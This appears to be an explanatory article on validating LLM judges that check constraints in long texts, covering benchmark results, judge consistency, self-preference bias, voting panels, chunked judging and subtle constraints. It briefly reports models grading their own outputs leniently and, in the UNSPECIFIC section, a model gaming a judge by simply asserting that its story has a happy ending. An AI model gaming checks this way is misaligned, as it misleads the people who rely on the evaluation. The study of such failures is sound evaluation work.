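| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 82.2% | 0.59 | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 84.8% | 0.60 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 82.1% | 0.61 | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
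| GPT-5.2 | Off | 77.5% | 0.59 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% |
| Always "yes" | None | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |

The last row shows a hypothetical judge that always answers "yes", which would match 555 of the 653 labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, matched only about five more. Eight of the eleven runs were less accurate than always answering "yes".

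Macro-F1 separates the real judges from the constant judge, which always answers "yes". The constant judge's F1 is 2 × 555 / (653 + 555), or 0.92, for the "yes" label and zero for "partial" and "no", which it never uses. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.92 / 3, or 0.31. Every real judge scored higher, but the best macro-F1 was 0.64, so even that judge could still have made many errors on the 98 constraints that a response had failed wholly or in part.

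Lee and colleagues measured inconsistency in three ways. They used a temperature of 1.0 for the five repeated runs, which makes the model choose its words partly at random. If four runs return "yes" and one returns "no", the constraint counts as changed. A second version of this measure counts the pairs of runs that disagree, which in this example is four out of ten.

The other two measures used a temperature of zero to remove most of that randomness. One altered the judging prompt by reordering the constraints, reformatting the list or moving the sections. The other used the 201 rewritten responses. For most judges, each kind of change altered between 3% and 9% of the labels, and changing the prompt usually altered more labels than changing the response. Llama 3.2 3B changed 10.5% of its labels when the prompt changed, or 27.6% if answers that a program couldn't read also count as changes.

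A judge can be consistent but inaccurate, like the one that always answers "yes" and so finds no faults. When altering the prompt or response changed whether a label was correct, about half of the changes in most settings made a wrong label correct. Longer checklists did not make judges less stable. Repeated runs disagreed most on instructions with only two constraints, perhaps because those constraints were broader and had less clear boundaries.

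The texts were short. The instructions averaged 102 words, and published examples of the responses include two sentences about a pond and a fox, and a single game rating.

### Partly met constraints

Most judges in *MCJudgeBench* were weakest on constraints that were partly met, which they labelled "yes" more often than "partial". Peng and colleagues read through the errors of leading models and found a similar fault, in which a judge found some relevant evidence and treated it as complete. For example, one checklist item required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification. The row had other details about the study, and the judge passed it. In the lighthouse story, a judge might see dates on the first several chapters and pass all ten.

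Two features of *MCJudgeBench* probably added to this. Its prompt limited "partial" to cases with clear evidence that a constraint was partly met, which discourages judges from using the label when in doubt. And since 85% of the constraints were fully met, a judge that answers "yes" when in doubt will usually be right. Lee and colleagues did not test either explanation. There were also only 33 "partial" cases, so each one changes that label's detection rate by three percentage points.

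Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 for all four judges tested with and without it, and raised accuracy for three of them. But it also made three of the four less stable over repeated runs. The share of labels that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning improves some borderline decisions while adding variation to others.

Judges can also be too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with human experts on 89% to 98% of the items the experts had marked as violated, but on only 22% to 49% of those marked as satisfied. Peng and colleagues saw judges add requirements, such as a particular word that the checklist did not include. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's frequent "partially satisfied" answers in the *Suri* comparison may be a milder case. A judge's strictness depends on the model, the task and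 the people who set the gold labels, so it has to be measured each time.

### How the gold labels arose

A judge's score also depends on where the correct answers came from. *SEQUOR* set them in advance by pairing 500 constraints with 500 tasks and having two strong models write one response that obeyed each constraint and one that broke it. The best of four judges, GLM-4.7, recognised 98.6% of the violations and 91.1% of the compliant responses. GPT-oss-120B, which *SEQUOR* used for its main experiments because the model was more efficient, recognised 98.8% and 88.3%.

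These figures probably overstate how well the judges detect violations. A model told to break a rule tends to break it openly, whereas a writer trying to comply may break it only once, late in a long text. Some of the judges' apparent errors on compliant responses may be errors in the gold labels, since a model told to obey can fail and the researchers inspected only a subset. The constraints were also easier than average for these judges, because three of the four had helped to filter the pool, and constraints on which those three often disagreed were removed.

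Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, used GPT-4o mini to judge marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. It scored one constraint at a time from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted each score to a pass or a fail at the halfway point. Two experts then labelled 250 responses to check the judge's verdicts. The judge's agreement with the two experts was 0.82 and 0.83, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94, on a statistic the paper doesn't name.

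If 0.82 is simple agreement, much of it could come from easy passes. The judge handled eight types of constraint, and on six of them every model tested passed at least 92% of the time, often more than 99%. These rates may be high partly because 5 out of 10 counts as a pass, and a judge has to be quite critical to score lower. Without separate error rates for passes and fails, we can't tell from the 0.82 how many violations the judge missed.

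Pan and colleagues used models to set most of their labels. When four judges disagreed even after looking at a constraint separately, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the arguments, and the researchers kept the item only if those two agreed. People who checked a sample of 160 items agreed with the labels 85% of the time (kappa 0.70). On the hard items, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56%, barely better than guessing, while o3, which had helped set the labels, scored highest at 84.8%.

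The labels in Peng and colleagues' study have the strongest basis. Two groups of people independently labelled all 2,458 items, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers rechecked every disagreement against the text. On the research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the human groups averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On the transcripts, the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4% and the human groups 90.5%. The human scores are slightly inflated because wherever both groups agreed, their shared answer became the final label.

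This is good evidence that leading models can check clear, factual requirements in texts of several thousand words. But the researchers had removed subjective and ambiguous items, so the result provides little evidence on whether a judge can tell if a mood darkens steadily.

The same caution applies to *SLR-Eval*. On 852 criteria about software specifications, a single judge agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, and two human reviewers agreed with each other 89.6%. The judge may still make different kinds of mistakes, since people may disagree mainly on borderline items while a judge misses obvious ones.

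### Judges that favour their own work

A judge may grade its own text more leniently than other models' text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this using only constraints that a text had failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own texts by the rate at which it wrongly passed texts from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge wrongly passes 13% of the failed constraints in its own texts and 10% of those in unrelated models' texts, the ratio is 1.3.

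On IFEval, where code determines the correct answer, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two. Qwen3 235B had a ratio of 1.30, with a 95% interval of 1.11 to 1.48. GPT-5 had a higher ratio, 1.47, but its interval of 0.48 to 2.53 includes 1, which would mean no bias.

The effect was much larger on programming tests, where GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures. This could be because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder for any judge to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how difficult they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, though it was zero in the easiest. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more, on a 100-point scale, than its general leniency would explain.

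Models don't always favor their own texts. In GAMUT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored their own answers within 0.3 points of the score the other gave them. The Llama models in the medical test judged their own failures more strictly than those of other models. But a user can't know in advance whether a judge will favor its own texts, so the simplest precaution is to choose one from a different family than the models that wrote them. In *MCJudgeBench*, Qwen3.5-4B judged responses from a model in its own family, which may have raised its accuracy.

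### Repeated votes and panels

Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes some random errors, but it makes results worse where the judge is usually wrong. If a judge is right with probability p on each run, the majority of three runs is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Voting therefore raises a 70% chance of a correct verdict to 78%, as with three human readers, but lowers a 30% chance to 22%.

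Peng and colleagues found both effects. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, and it was larger on transcripts than on reports. But GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more than half the time on about a fifth of the transcript items. On those items, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority of five was right 4.4% of the time.

Different models make different mistakes, so a mixed panel might do better. Among three leading judges in the same study, on average only 16% of errors on reports and 21% on transcripts overlapped. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. In *SLR-Eval*, taking the majority of nine verdicts raised agreement with each of the two human reviewers by about one point.

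A panel of models can also be less accurate than its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median of three models' verdicts on several datasets. The median was less accurate than the best single judge on all of them, by up to 14.7 points.

### Validating a judge before use

Few of these figures carry over to a new task, so anyone using a judge should test it on their own texts and constraints. For the lighthouse stories, the test could run as follows.

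1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings. Decide which error rates would be acceptable before seeing any results.
2. Have people label a sample of real stories, question by question. Keep half of them aside for a final test.
3. Add faulty copies like those that tested the checklist, because real violations may be too rare to measure. Vary the chapter in which the keeper speaks, put some lines in memories, leave out some quotation marks, and sometimes call him "the old man".
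4. Plant near misses too, such as a nod or a written note, which should still pass.
5. Run the judge and record a separate error rate for each gold label on each question. With three labels, count how often the judge turned each gold label into each of the others.
6. Repeat some runs, and reorder the prompt or reword parts of the stories in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict. Count how many verdicts change.
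7. Read the quotations and reasons behind the errors, correct the prompt, and measure the error rates again on the stories kept aside.
8. Compare the result with a judge that always answers "met" and with a second human reader.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide which kind of error it makes. On 30 stories in which the keeper speaks and 30 in which he doesn't, a judge that misses 9 violations (false accepts) and a judge that reports 9 violations that aren't there (false rejects) are both right 85% of the time if they make no other errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting both error rates for each line of a checklist and warns against relying on one reliability figure for the whole list. Correcting the scores later also requires these two rates.

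A perfect result on ten stories with one planted violation each is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. A judge that misses one violation in ten would still catch all ten 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 30 planted violations, it would catch them all only 4% of the time. Planted violations may also be easier to notice than natural ones, especially if they clash with the surrounding text, so results for the two should be reported separately.

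The test needs repeating whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of story changes. This applies even if the new model is an upgrade, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that upgrading a judge did not reliably make it better. If you keep the labelled stories and planted copies, only the judge has to run again for each new test.

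## Judging constraints across thousands of words

A judge that does well on short responses, such as those in *MCJudgeBench*, may still do badly on long ones. In a long story, the evidence may be scattered across distant chapters, and a violation may be only a few words long. For example, if a keeper who must never speak says "Get back from the rocks!" once, those words make up about 0.1% of a 4,000-word story and 0.01% of a 40,000-word one.

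In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models notice a small fault in a long text. They generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each, one with a false statement or harmful content inserted and the other with a similar but harmless sentence in the same place. The model had to prefer the harmless copy. GPT-4o did relatively well at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer texts, and it was weakest when the fault was in the middle. A smaller model trained only to output a score was less affected by length, but it noticed faults best near the end. Both models are now old, so newer judges may do much better, but the result still supports varying the position of planted violations when testing a judge.

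The main part of the same benchmark is weaker evidence. It asks judge models to pick the best of several responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. For four of its five kinds of task, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro determined which response counted as best, so a judge can score well by sharing those two models' preferences.

Judges also tend to report fewer faults than a long text contains. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, had three models mark the errors in translations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received whole documents, which averaged 507 tokens, its error lists were about 300 tokens long. When it received the same documents in segments of about 100 tokens, its lists totaled about 1,000 tokens per document. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes the same problem in stories of 50,000 and 100,000 words, where the number of contradictions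 a judge reports grows far more slowly than the story.

A judge can sometimes reach the right verdict from an incomplete list. If the keeper must never speak but does so ten times, a judge that finds only three of the lines still correctly fails the story. The judge is most likely to pass the story wrongly when the keeper speaks only once, because it may miss that single line.

### LongJudgeBench: which long text is better?

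Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench from six datasets whose outputs average 9,250 tokens. They tested eight judges, made from seven models, one of which ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each judge worked in up to four settings: with the text alone, with scoring criteria, with a reference (such as a correct answer or an expert's report), and with both criteria and a reference. For most datasets, accuracy is the share of pairs of texts that the judge ranks as the human experts did. A tie counts as correct only if the experts' scores also tied.

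The table gives the average accuracy of the eight judges in the first three settings.

| Dataset | What the judge decides | Text alone | With criteria | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Which research report is better | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| RealDeepResearch | Which report is better organised, better presented and less biased | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| SurGE, structure | Which scientific survey is better organised | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
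| SurGE, content | Which survey has better content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Which creative text is better | 57.7% | 57.8% | No references |
| VerifyBench | Whether a final answer is correct | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% |
| MA | Which medical review has more insight | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% |

Of the 32 combinations of judge and setting, Qwen3-Max with references had the highest average, at 67.4%. Only 12 exceeded 60%.

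Criteria helped a lot on one set of research reports but made judges worse on survey content and medical reviews. References raised the average by about six points on the datasets that had them, and roughly three quarters of that gain came from VerifyBench, where the reference gives the right answer. Giving judges both references and criteria worked slightly worse on average than giving them references alone. With both, Qwen3-Max's accuracy on survey structure fell from 82% to 50%.

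Some of the low scores have causes other than poor reading. The human experts behind DeepResearch Bench agreed with each other only 68% of the time. Chen and colleagues counted refusals and prompts too long for the model as wrong answers. The order of the texts also swayed some judges. When the researchers swapped the two creative texts in a pair, GPT-4o mini contradicted its first choice 78.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% for Kimi K2.6.

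Longer texts were harder to judge on some datasets but not others. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges with the text alone. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench, but was highest in the second-shortest group on DeepResearch Bench. Some judges did better with longer texts on creative writing, and there was no clear trend on the medical reviews.

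Even where accuracy fell, length may not have been the cause. SurGE compares four surveys on each topic. Surveys from its simplest system average 2,156 tokens, while those from the others average 23,000 to 47,000. Based on these averages, the shorter half of the pairs are exactly the ones that include the simplest system. Those pairs may be easier to judge because one survey is obviously thinner.

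A judge can mistake broad coverage for a good answer. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst in a chemistry program when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on the program's syntax and other general topics, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A narrow question, such as whether the response explains how to choose the field's direction when the orientation is unknown, would probably have exposed the gap. Chen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

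LongJudgeBench is only indirect evidence about constraint checking because it mostly measures preference and quality. DeepResearch Bench's human scores include instruction following, but only as one of four parts of the total score. VerifyBench requires a yes-or-no judgment, but about whether an answer is correct. An accuracy of 67% on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a judge would miss a third of broken constraints.

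### SLR-Eval: narrow questions about a numbered list

*SLR-Eval* comes closer to checking constraints. Models read a proposed change to a large software project, such as Linux, and list its flaws with a fix for each. The criteria for judging these lists come from the project experts' reviews. One criterion requires the model to notice that a waiting limit has no clear starting point. On these criteria, a single model verdict matched a human reviewer about 90% of the time, as often as two reviewers matched each other.

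Most criteria were unmet, so a judge that always answered "unsatisfied" would have matched the reviewers about 70% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this, was almost the same between a model and a person (0.74) as between two people (0.75).

The published rates also show that the judges erred by denying credit that was due. The reviewers agreed that about 211 criteria were satisfied and about 552 were not. A panel combining nine model verdicts matched the reviewers on all 552 unsatisfied criteria but denied credit for 32 of the 211 satisfied ones, or 15%. The judges' instructions probably contributed, since they allowed no credit for partial coverage. For a "never" constraint, the same reluctance to accept evidence could instead lead a judge to miss a real violation.

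*SLR-Eval* doesn't report the length of the outputs, which are tables of numbered rows, each with a flaw, a fix and supporting evidence. Two of the stronger models wrote about 21 or 22 rows per task, and another wrote 32 for one proposal. At 50 words a row, 21 rows would come to just over 1,000 words, so many outputs are probably long-form, though not continuous prose.

Several differences could explain why judges did so much better here than on LongJudgeBench:

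- Each criterion asks about one point, whereas a preference combines many.
- Most criteria are "somewhere" constraints, so one row can settle them.
- The numbered rows already divide the output into short pieces.
- The judges were newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.
- The human labels were more consistent.

Neither study includes an experiment that separates these causes, but the kind of question probably matters a great deal. Peng and colleagues' best judge did as well as people on clear, factual requirements in research reports not much shorter than LongJudgeBench's outputs, so length alone can't explain the low scores on LongJudgeBench.

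### Whole text, pieces or selected passages

There are four main ways to show a judge a long text.

| Method | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one call | The judge can connect distant passages | It overlooks a single sentence |
| Each piece on its own | The judge reads a short text | It lacks context, such as who "the old man" is |
| One piece at a time, with the whole text in view | The judge has a narrow task and full context | The cost rises quickly with length |
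| Selected passages only | The judge reads very little | It never sees what the search missed |

Domhan and Zhu tested the third method by giving the judge the full original and translation but asking about one sentence at a time. The number of errors it found varied much less with text length, and on long texts the errors it marked overlapped more with those people had marked. Showing the judge examples of similar length helped only slightly.

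The experiment's longest texts, averaging 2,713 tokens, were five unrelated documents joined together. It therefore shows that a narrow focus helps with local errors, but not that it helps a judge connect distant parts of one story. The method also can't penalise a sentence the translator left out, because the judge never focuses on a missing sentence.

Including the whole text in every prompt uses many tokens. For the 6,000-token lighthouse story, asking about each of the ten chapters separately takes about 60,000 tokens per constraint. A novel ten times as long, with chapters of the same size, takes about 6 million. Many providers charge less for text repeated at the start of successive prompts, so putting the story first and the question about a particular chapter last lowers the cost.

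To find contradictions, *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* uses a similar method, building on ConStory-Bench from *Lost in Stories* (2026). In ConStory-Bench, a judge looks for one broad category of contradiction at a time and quotes its evidence. The benchmark reports errors per 10,000 words, which works for its stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words but gives too low a rate for longer ones if the judge misses errors in them. The later paper therefore puts a marker about 10,000 words before the end of the story and tells the judge to report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. The judge can still use everything before the marker as evidence. This makes scores comparable across lengths, but contradictions wholly before the marker go unreported. Checking a whole novel would require moving the 10,000-word window through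 it step by step.

A judge can also fail to finish its response when the piece is very long. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), a judge labelled each paragraph of long records of model reasoning. With 6,000-token segments, 83% of its responses repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, compared with 7% at 2,000 tokens. That judge had to write a label for every paragraph, so a judge that gives one verdict may be able to handle longer pieces. It still makes sense to count unfinished responses, because a program could mistake one for a clean result.

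Selecting passages for the judge to read works well when a constraint requires something to appear somewhere in the story. If a search finds the sentence about the brother's debt, the judge can confirm it and stop. If the search finds nothing, the judge should read the relevant chapters before marking the constraint as failed. A missed passage does more harm when the constraint is that the keeper never speaks. If the search finds 90% of spoken lines and the judge recognises 95% of those it sees, they will catch a single line about 86% of the time, and a better judge could raise that to 90% at most.

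A model, rather than a keyword search, can select the passages. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that a model asked to highlight the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles tended to highlight too much. For constraint checking, this is safer than highlighting too little, since the judge can dismiss an irrelevant passage but can't recover a missing one. However, the study tested relevance to search queries, and finding a subtle violation may be harder. Chen and colleagues list judging with retrieved passages among the designs that still need testing. None of these studies compares all four methods on the same long texts with human labels for each constraint, so choosing the best method for a particular task requires a trial on labelled examples.

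### Combining the verdicts on parts of one text

When a judge reads a text in pieces, a program has to combine the judge's answers into one verdict per constraint. The rule for combining them depends on the constraint's logical form.

| Form | What to ask about each piece | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How many are there? | Add the counts and compare the total with the limit |
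| Somewhere | Does it appear here? | Pass if it appears in at least one piece |
| Everywhere | Does this piece meet the requirement? | Pass if every required piece exists and meets it |
| Never | Does anything here break the rule? | Pass if nothing in any piece breaks it |
| Order | Which of the events happen here, and where? | Find the first occurrence of each and compare their positions |
| Whole-text | What would help to compare this piece with the others? | Give the notes, or the whole text, to a final judge |

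For the middle rows, let vᵢ be 1 if the answer for piece i is yes and 0 if it is no. A "somewhere" constraint passes when the largest vᵢ is 1, an "everywhere" constraint when the smallest vᵢ is 1, and a "never" constraint when the largest vᵢ is 0. Averaging the vᵢ would be a mistake, because a story in which the keeper speaks in one piece out of twenty still breaks the rule, even though 95% of its pieces follow it.

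One confirmed spoken line fails the story, even if the judge is unsure about other pieces. If there is no confirmed line but the judge is unsure about any piece, the verdict for the whole story is "unsure".

The pieces should begin and end at chapter or scene breaks where possible, because a cut mid-conversation can separate a line of dialogue from the words that show who is speaking. Overlapping pieces reduce this problem, but a program must then avoid counting the same item twice.

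A rule isn't enough to check a constraint on the whole text, such as a mood that must darken over ten chapters. One judge can note each chapter's events and tone, and a final judge can compare the ten notes. But the final judge will miss anything left out of the notes, such as a small hint in chapter 4 that the narrator lied. For a 4,000-word story, it's probably better to have a judge read the whole text.

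### Block-by-block checking in practice

*MemoryRewardBench* uses the block-by-block check described earlier to choose correct examples for much of its long-form writing data, accepting only texts that satisfy every constraint. It creates most of the incorrect versions by changing or removing constraints before a model writes the text.

Checking every block against every constraint works well when the instructions specify what belongs in each block, as they do in *LongGenbench*. The lighthouse story only has to mention the debt once, in chapter 1 or 2, so checking every chapter for it would wrongly fail nearly all of them.

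The benchmark then tests whether other judges can pick the correct version. On its 800 pairs of long-form outputs, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, choosing correctly 87.1% of the time, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.4%. Guessing would give 50%, but the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, which can push a score below that. The judges compared two texts rather than checking one alone. The incorrect versions also came from deliberately altered instructions, so natural violations may be harder to notice.

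Accuracy didn't always fall with length here either. Across all the benchmark's tasks, which also include reasoning and dialogue, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 70.9% at 8,000 tokens to 79.7% at 16,000, then fell to 68.8% at 128,000. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell much further over the same range, from 65.4% to 35.8%. In a separate test on long-form writing, judges' accuracy rose as the prompt included more of the constraints, up to about a quarter of them, then levelled off or declined.

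### How small errors add up

Suppose a judge reads a text in 20 pieces to check an "everywhere" constraint, and wrongly fails 3% of the pieces that meet it. If the errors are independent, a fully compliant text fails with probability

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

The judge would wrongly fail nearly half of the compliant texts, even though it is right about 97% of compliant pieces. As with the earlier 100-word passages, the same calculation applies to false alarms on "never" constraints and false passes on "somewhere" constraints.

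A judge's errors may not be independent. If it misreads a habit of style that runs through every piece of a text, its errors will cluster in the few texts with that habit. With a 3% error rate on each of 20 pieces, the share of good texts that fail could be anywhere from 3%, if the errors always occur together, to 60%, if they never do. Evaluators should therefore measure the error rate on whole texts as well as on pieces.

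To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% with 20 independent pieces, the judge could wrongly fail only about 0.26% of them. Using fewer pieces is easier than reaching that rate. A 6,000-token story fits into three pieces of 2,000 tokens, and if the judge wrongly fails 3% of pieces, about 9% of good stories would fail. The 3% rate may change with piece size, so the checker has to measure it again.

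Requiring two failed pieces before failing a text would lower the false-alarm rate from 46% to 12%. It would also pass almost every story in which the keeper speaks once, so it is a poor rule for "never" constraints.

A second check of every failed piece works better. If the second judge wrongly upholds one false alarm in five, the false-alarm rate per piece drops from 3% to 0.6%, and only about 11% of compliant 20-piece texts fail. If the first judge catches 90% of real violations and the second dismisses one in ten of those, the two together catch 81%. A person can do the second check when few passages are flagged. In 100 compliant texts of 20 pieces each, a 3% rate would produce about 60 false alarms, which is far less to read than 100 full texts.

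## Scoring subtle and unstated constraints

Model judges do best on clear, factual requirements. The lighthouse list also includes a mood that darkens, a lie that the ending only hints at, and an audience of twelve-year-olds. Such constraints are hard to score for different reasons, though people tend to call them all subtle or implicit. A more careful reading helps with only some of them.

| Difficulty | Example | What is uncertain | What could settle it |
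|---|---|---|---|
| Vague boundary | The mood darkens steadily | How much variation "steadily" allows | Written descriptions of each level, agreed before anyone reads the stories |
| Suggestion | The ending hints that the narrator lied | Whether readers will draw the inference | Two conflicting passages, and readers who notice the conflict unprompted |
| Derivation | The last chapter takes place on the shortest day of the year | Which date the teacher means | A written derivation, followed by an ordinary check |
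| Unstated expectation | Nothing graphic happens | Whether the requirement exists | Lists made independently by people who have seen only the instruction |

A constraint can be both unstated and subtle. The teacher never mentioned graphic violence, and even if everyone agrees that she would object to it, someone still has to decide what counts as graphic.

### Constraints that have to be worked out

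Suppose the teacher's instruction also says that chapter 10 must open with the date of the shortest day of the year. A checker first has to work out that date, usually 21 or 22 December in the northern hemisphere, and a program can then compare it with the date in the chapter. If the lighthouse is in Tasmania, the right date is in June, so the checker should record its assumptions along with the answer. The news-style rules in *LongWeave* need a similar step, because a judge needs the rule to spot a violation.

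Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImpRIF*, built a large set of such constraints. They define an implicit reasoning instruction as one in which the reader must infer some constraints through knowledge, logical judgement or arithmetic. They represent each constraint as a graph without loops, in which an arrow runs from each step to any step that needs its result. There are three kinds of step:

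- knowledge, such as recalling a fact
- mathematical, such as adding or comparing numbers
- conditional, such as testing whether something is true

One of their instructions requires a reply of between N − 1 and N + 1 sentences, where N is the number of Galilean moons of Jupiter. The knowledge step gives N = 4, the mathematical steps give 3 and 5, and the conditional step tests whether the reply has three to five sentences. The model being tested sees only the instruction, not the steps. A program can check the result because every fact has an objective answer.

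The program can pass a text even if the model worked out the constraint incorrectly. A model that used five as the number of Galilean moons would get a range of four to six sentences, and its text would pass if it had four or five. A pass therefore shows that the text meets the constraint, but it is weaker evidence that the model understood the instruction.

The test set has 2,365 instructions. GPT-5.2 did best among the existing models, meeting 85.5% of the constraints and every constraint in 62.2% of the instructions. Between the group of instructions with the fewest constraints and the group with the most, the share of constraints it met fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%, but the share of instructions it met in full fell from 77.7% to 46.4%. Most of that second drop therefore came from having more constraints to meet at once, not from each one becoming harder.

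Yang and colleagues also trained models to reason along the graphs. Their 32-billion-parameter model met every constraint in 57.6% of the instructions, up from 21.4% before training. The training and test instructions came from the same generator, which probably explains part of the gain. On five outside benchmarks, the average improvement was about 10 points.

We can learn little about literary inference from these results. The constraints concern features such as punctuation, paragraphs and keywords, and they depend on factual questions with one right answer. More than half of the test instructions are multi-turn conversations, some of which end with a request that conflicts with an earlier one, so a model may fail for reasons unrelated to inference. Yang and colleagues also did not compare "N is the number of Galilean moons" with "N is 4", which would have shown how much harder the hidden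 step made the task.

### Describing the levels of a vague constraint

Calculation can't determine what a word like "steadily" means in a constraint, so one approach is to score by degree. A judging template in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) labels each constraint as binary or continuous. The judge scores a binary constraint 0 or 1, and a continuous one, such as the level of detail, anywhere between 0 and 1. The judge doesn't have to choose between pass and fail for a continuous constraint, but the template doesn't describe what a score of 0.6 looks like, so two judges could give the same score to quite different texts.

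Anchored levels fix this by describing in words what earns each score. Writing them can also expose gaps in a simpler rule. The lighthouse checklist passes a story with one lighter chapter and fails a story with two. Read literally, it also passes a story whose ten chapters are all equally gloomy, because no chapter is lighter than the one before it. These levels close the gap:

| Level | Description | Verdict |
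|---|---|---|
| 2 | The last chapter is much darker than the first, at least six of the nine steps between chapters make the story darker, and at most one makes it lighter | Pass |
| 1 | The last chapter is darker than the first, but the story misses another condition for level 2 | Fail, recorded as partial |
| 0 | The last chapter is no darker than the first | Fail |

"Darker" needs a definition too. The teacher might say that a chapter is darker if the characters face a worse danger or loss, or if the narrator has less hope of escaping it. She could add a borderline example, such as a frightened joke during a storm, and specify that the joke doesn't make the chapter lighter.

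Another teacher might choose five and two instead of six and one. But setting numbers lets two readers who disagree find the step they disagree about, such as the one from chapter 5 to chapter 6.

### A worked example: the hinted lie

Suppose that in chapter 4 the narrator says he threw the lamp-room key into the harbour. In chapter 10 he reaches into his coat for a handkerchief and feels the key, "cold as ever". No one in the story says that he lied, but the reader can work it out because the narrator still has the key, and "as ever" suggests that he knew it was there.

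Two copies of the story differ from the original only at this point. In one, he finds only the handkerchief, and in the other, he finds the key and admits that he lied about it. The table shows how two badly instructed judges might treat the three versions.

| Chapter 10 | Right verdict | Judge told to reject all inference | Judge allowed any inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| He feels the key, "cold as ever" | Met | Not met | Met |
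| He finds only the handkerchief | Not met | Not met | Possibly met |
| He finds the key and admits the lie | Not met | Not met | Not met |

A judge told to count only what the text says outright will fail every version. It accepts that the narrator lied only if the story says so, which breaks the rule against stating it. The judge still scores two out of three, the same as one that always answers "not met", because it is wrong only about the accepted story.

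The ban on inference is meant to stop judges from treating a little relevant evidence as sufficient, which they sometimes do. But it can also lead them to accept texts that only claim to meet a constraint. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds to a request for a happy ending by adding "this story has a happy ending", which a judge that rejects inference would accept.

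A better prompt allows inference but makes the judge show each step:

```
REQUIREMENT
The ending suggests, without stating, that the narrator lied.

STEPS
1. Copy out the words in chapter 10 that suggest a lie.
2. Copy out the earlier statement that they cast doubt on.
3. Explain in one sentence how the two conflict.
4. Give the best innocent explanation for the conflict.
5. Copy out any words, anywhere in the story, in which the
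   narrator confesses or the story confirms the lie.
6. End with one verdict:
   MET          a lie is clearly the likelier explanation,
                and step 5 finds nothing
   NOT MET      there is no such conflict, the innocent
                explanation is likelier, or step 5 finds
                a confession or confirmation
   CANNOT TELL  both explanations are about equally likely,
                and step 5 finds nothing
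```

Step 4 matters because a contradiction isn't always a lie. There could be a second key, or the narrator could have misremembered. If chapter 2 mentions that the keeper had a spare cut, the second key becomes a much stronger explanation.

Paired texts work only if nothing else changes between them. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tests whether models take account of unstated conditions, and one of its pairs shows how easily other details can change. In one prompt, a user needs a car washed before a road trip the next day and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash five minutes away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In the paired prompt, the user is picking up a gift card from the car wash, so the right answer is to walk. The paper warns that the rewrite changes more than the hidden condition. A friend's birthday replaces the road trip, and either change could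 explain a different answer. Rewriting chapter 10 of the lighthouse story would cause the same problem, so it is better to change only a sentence or two.

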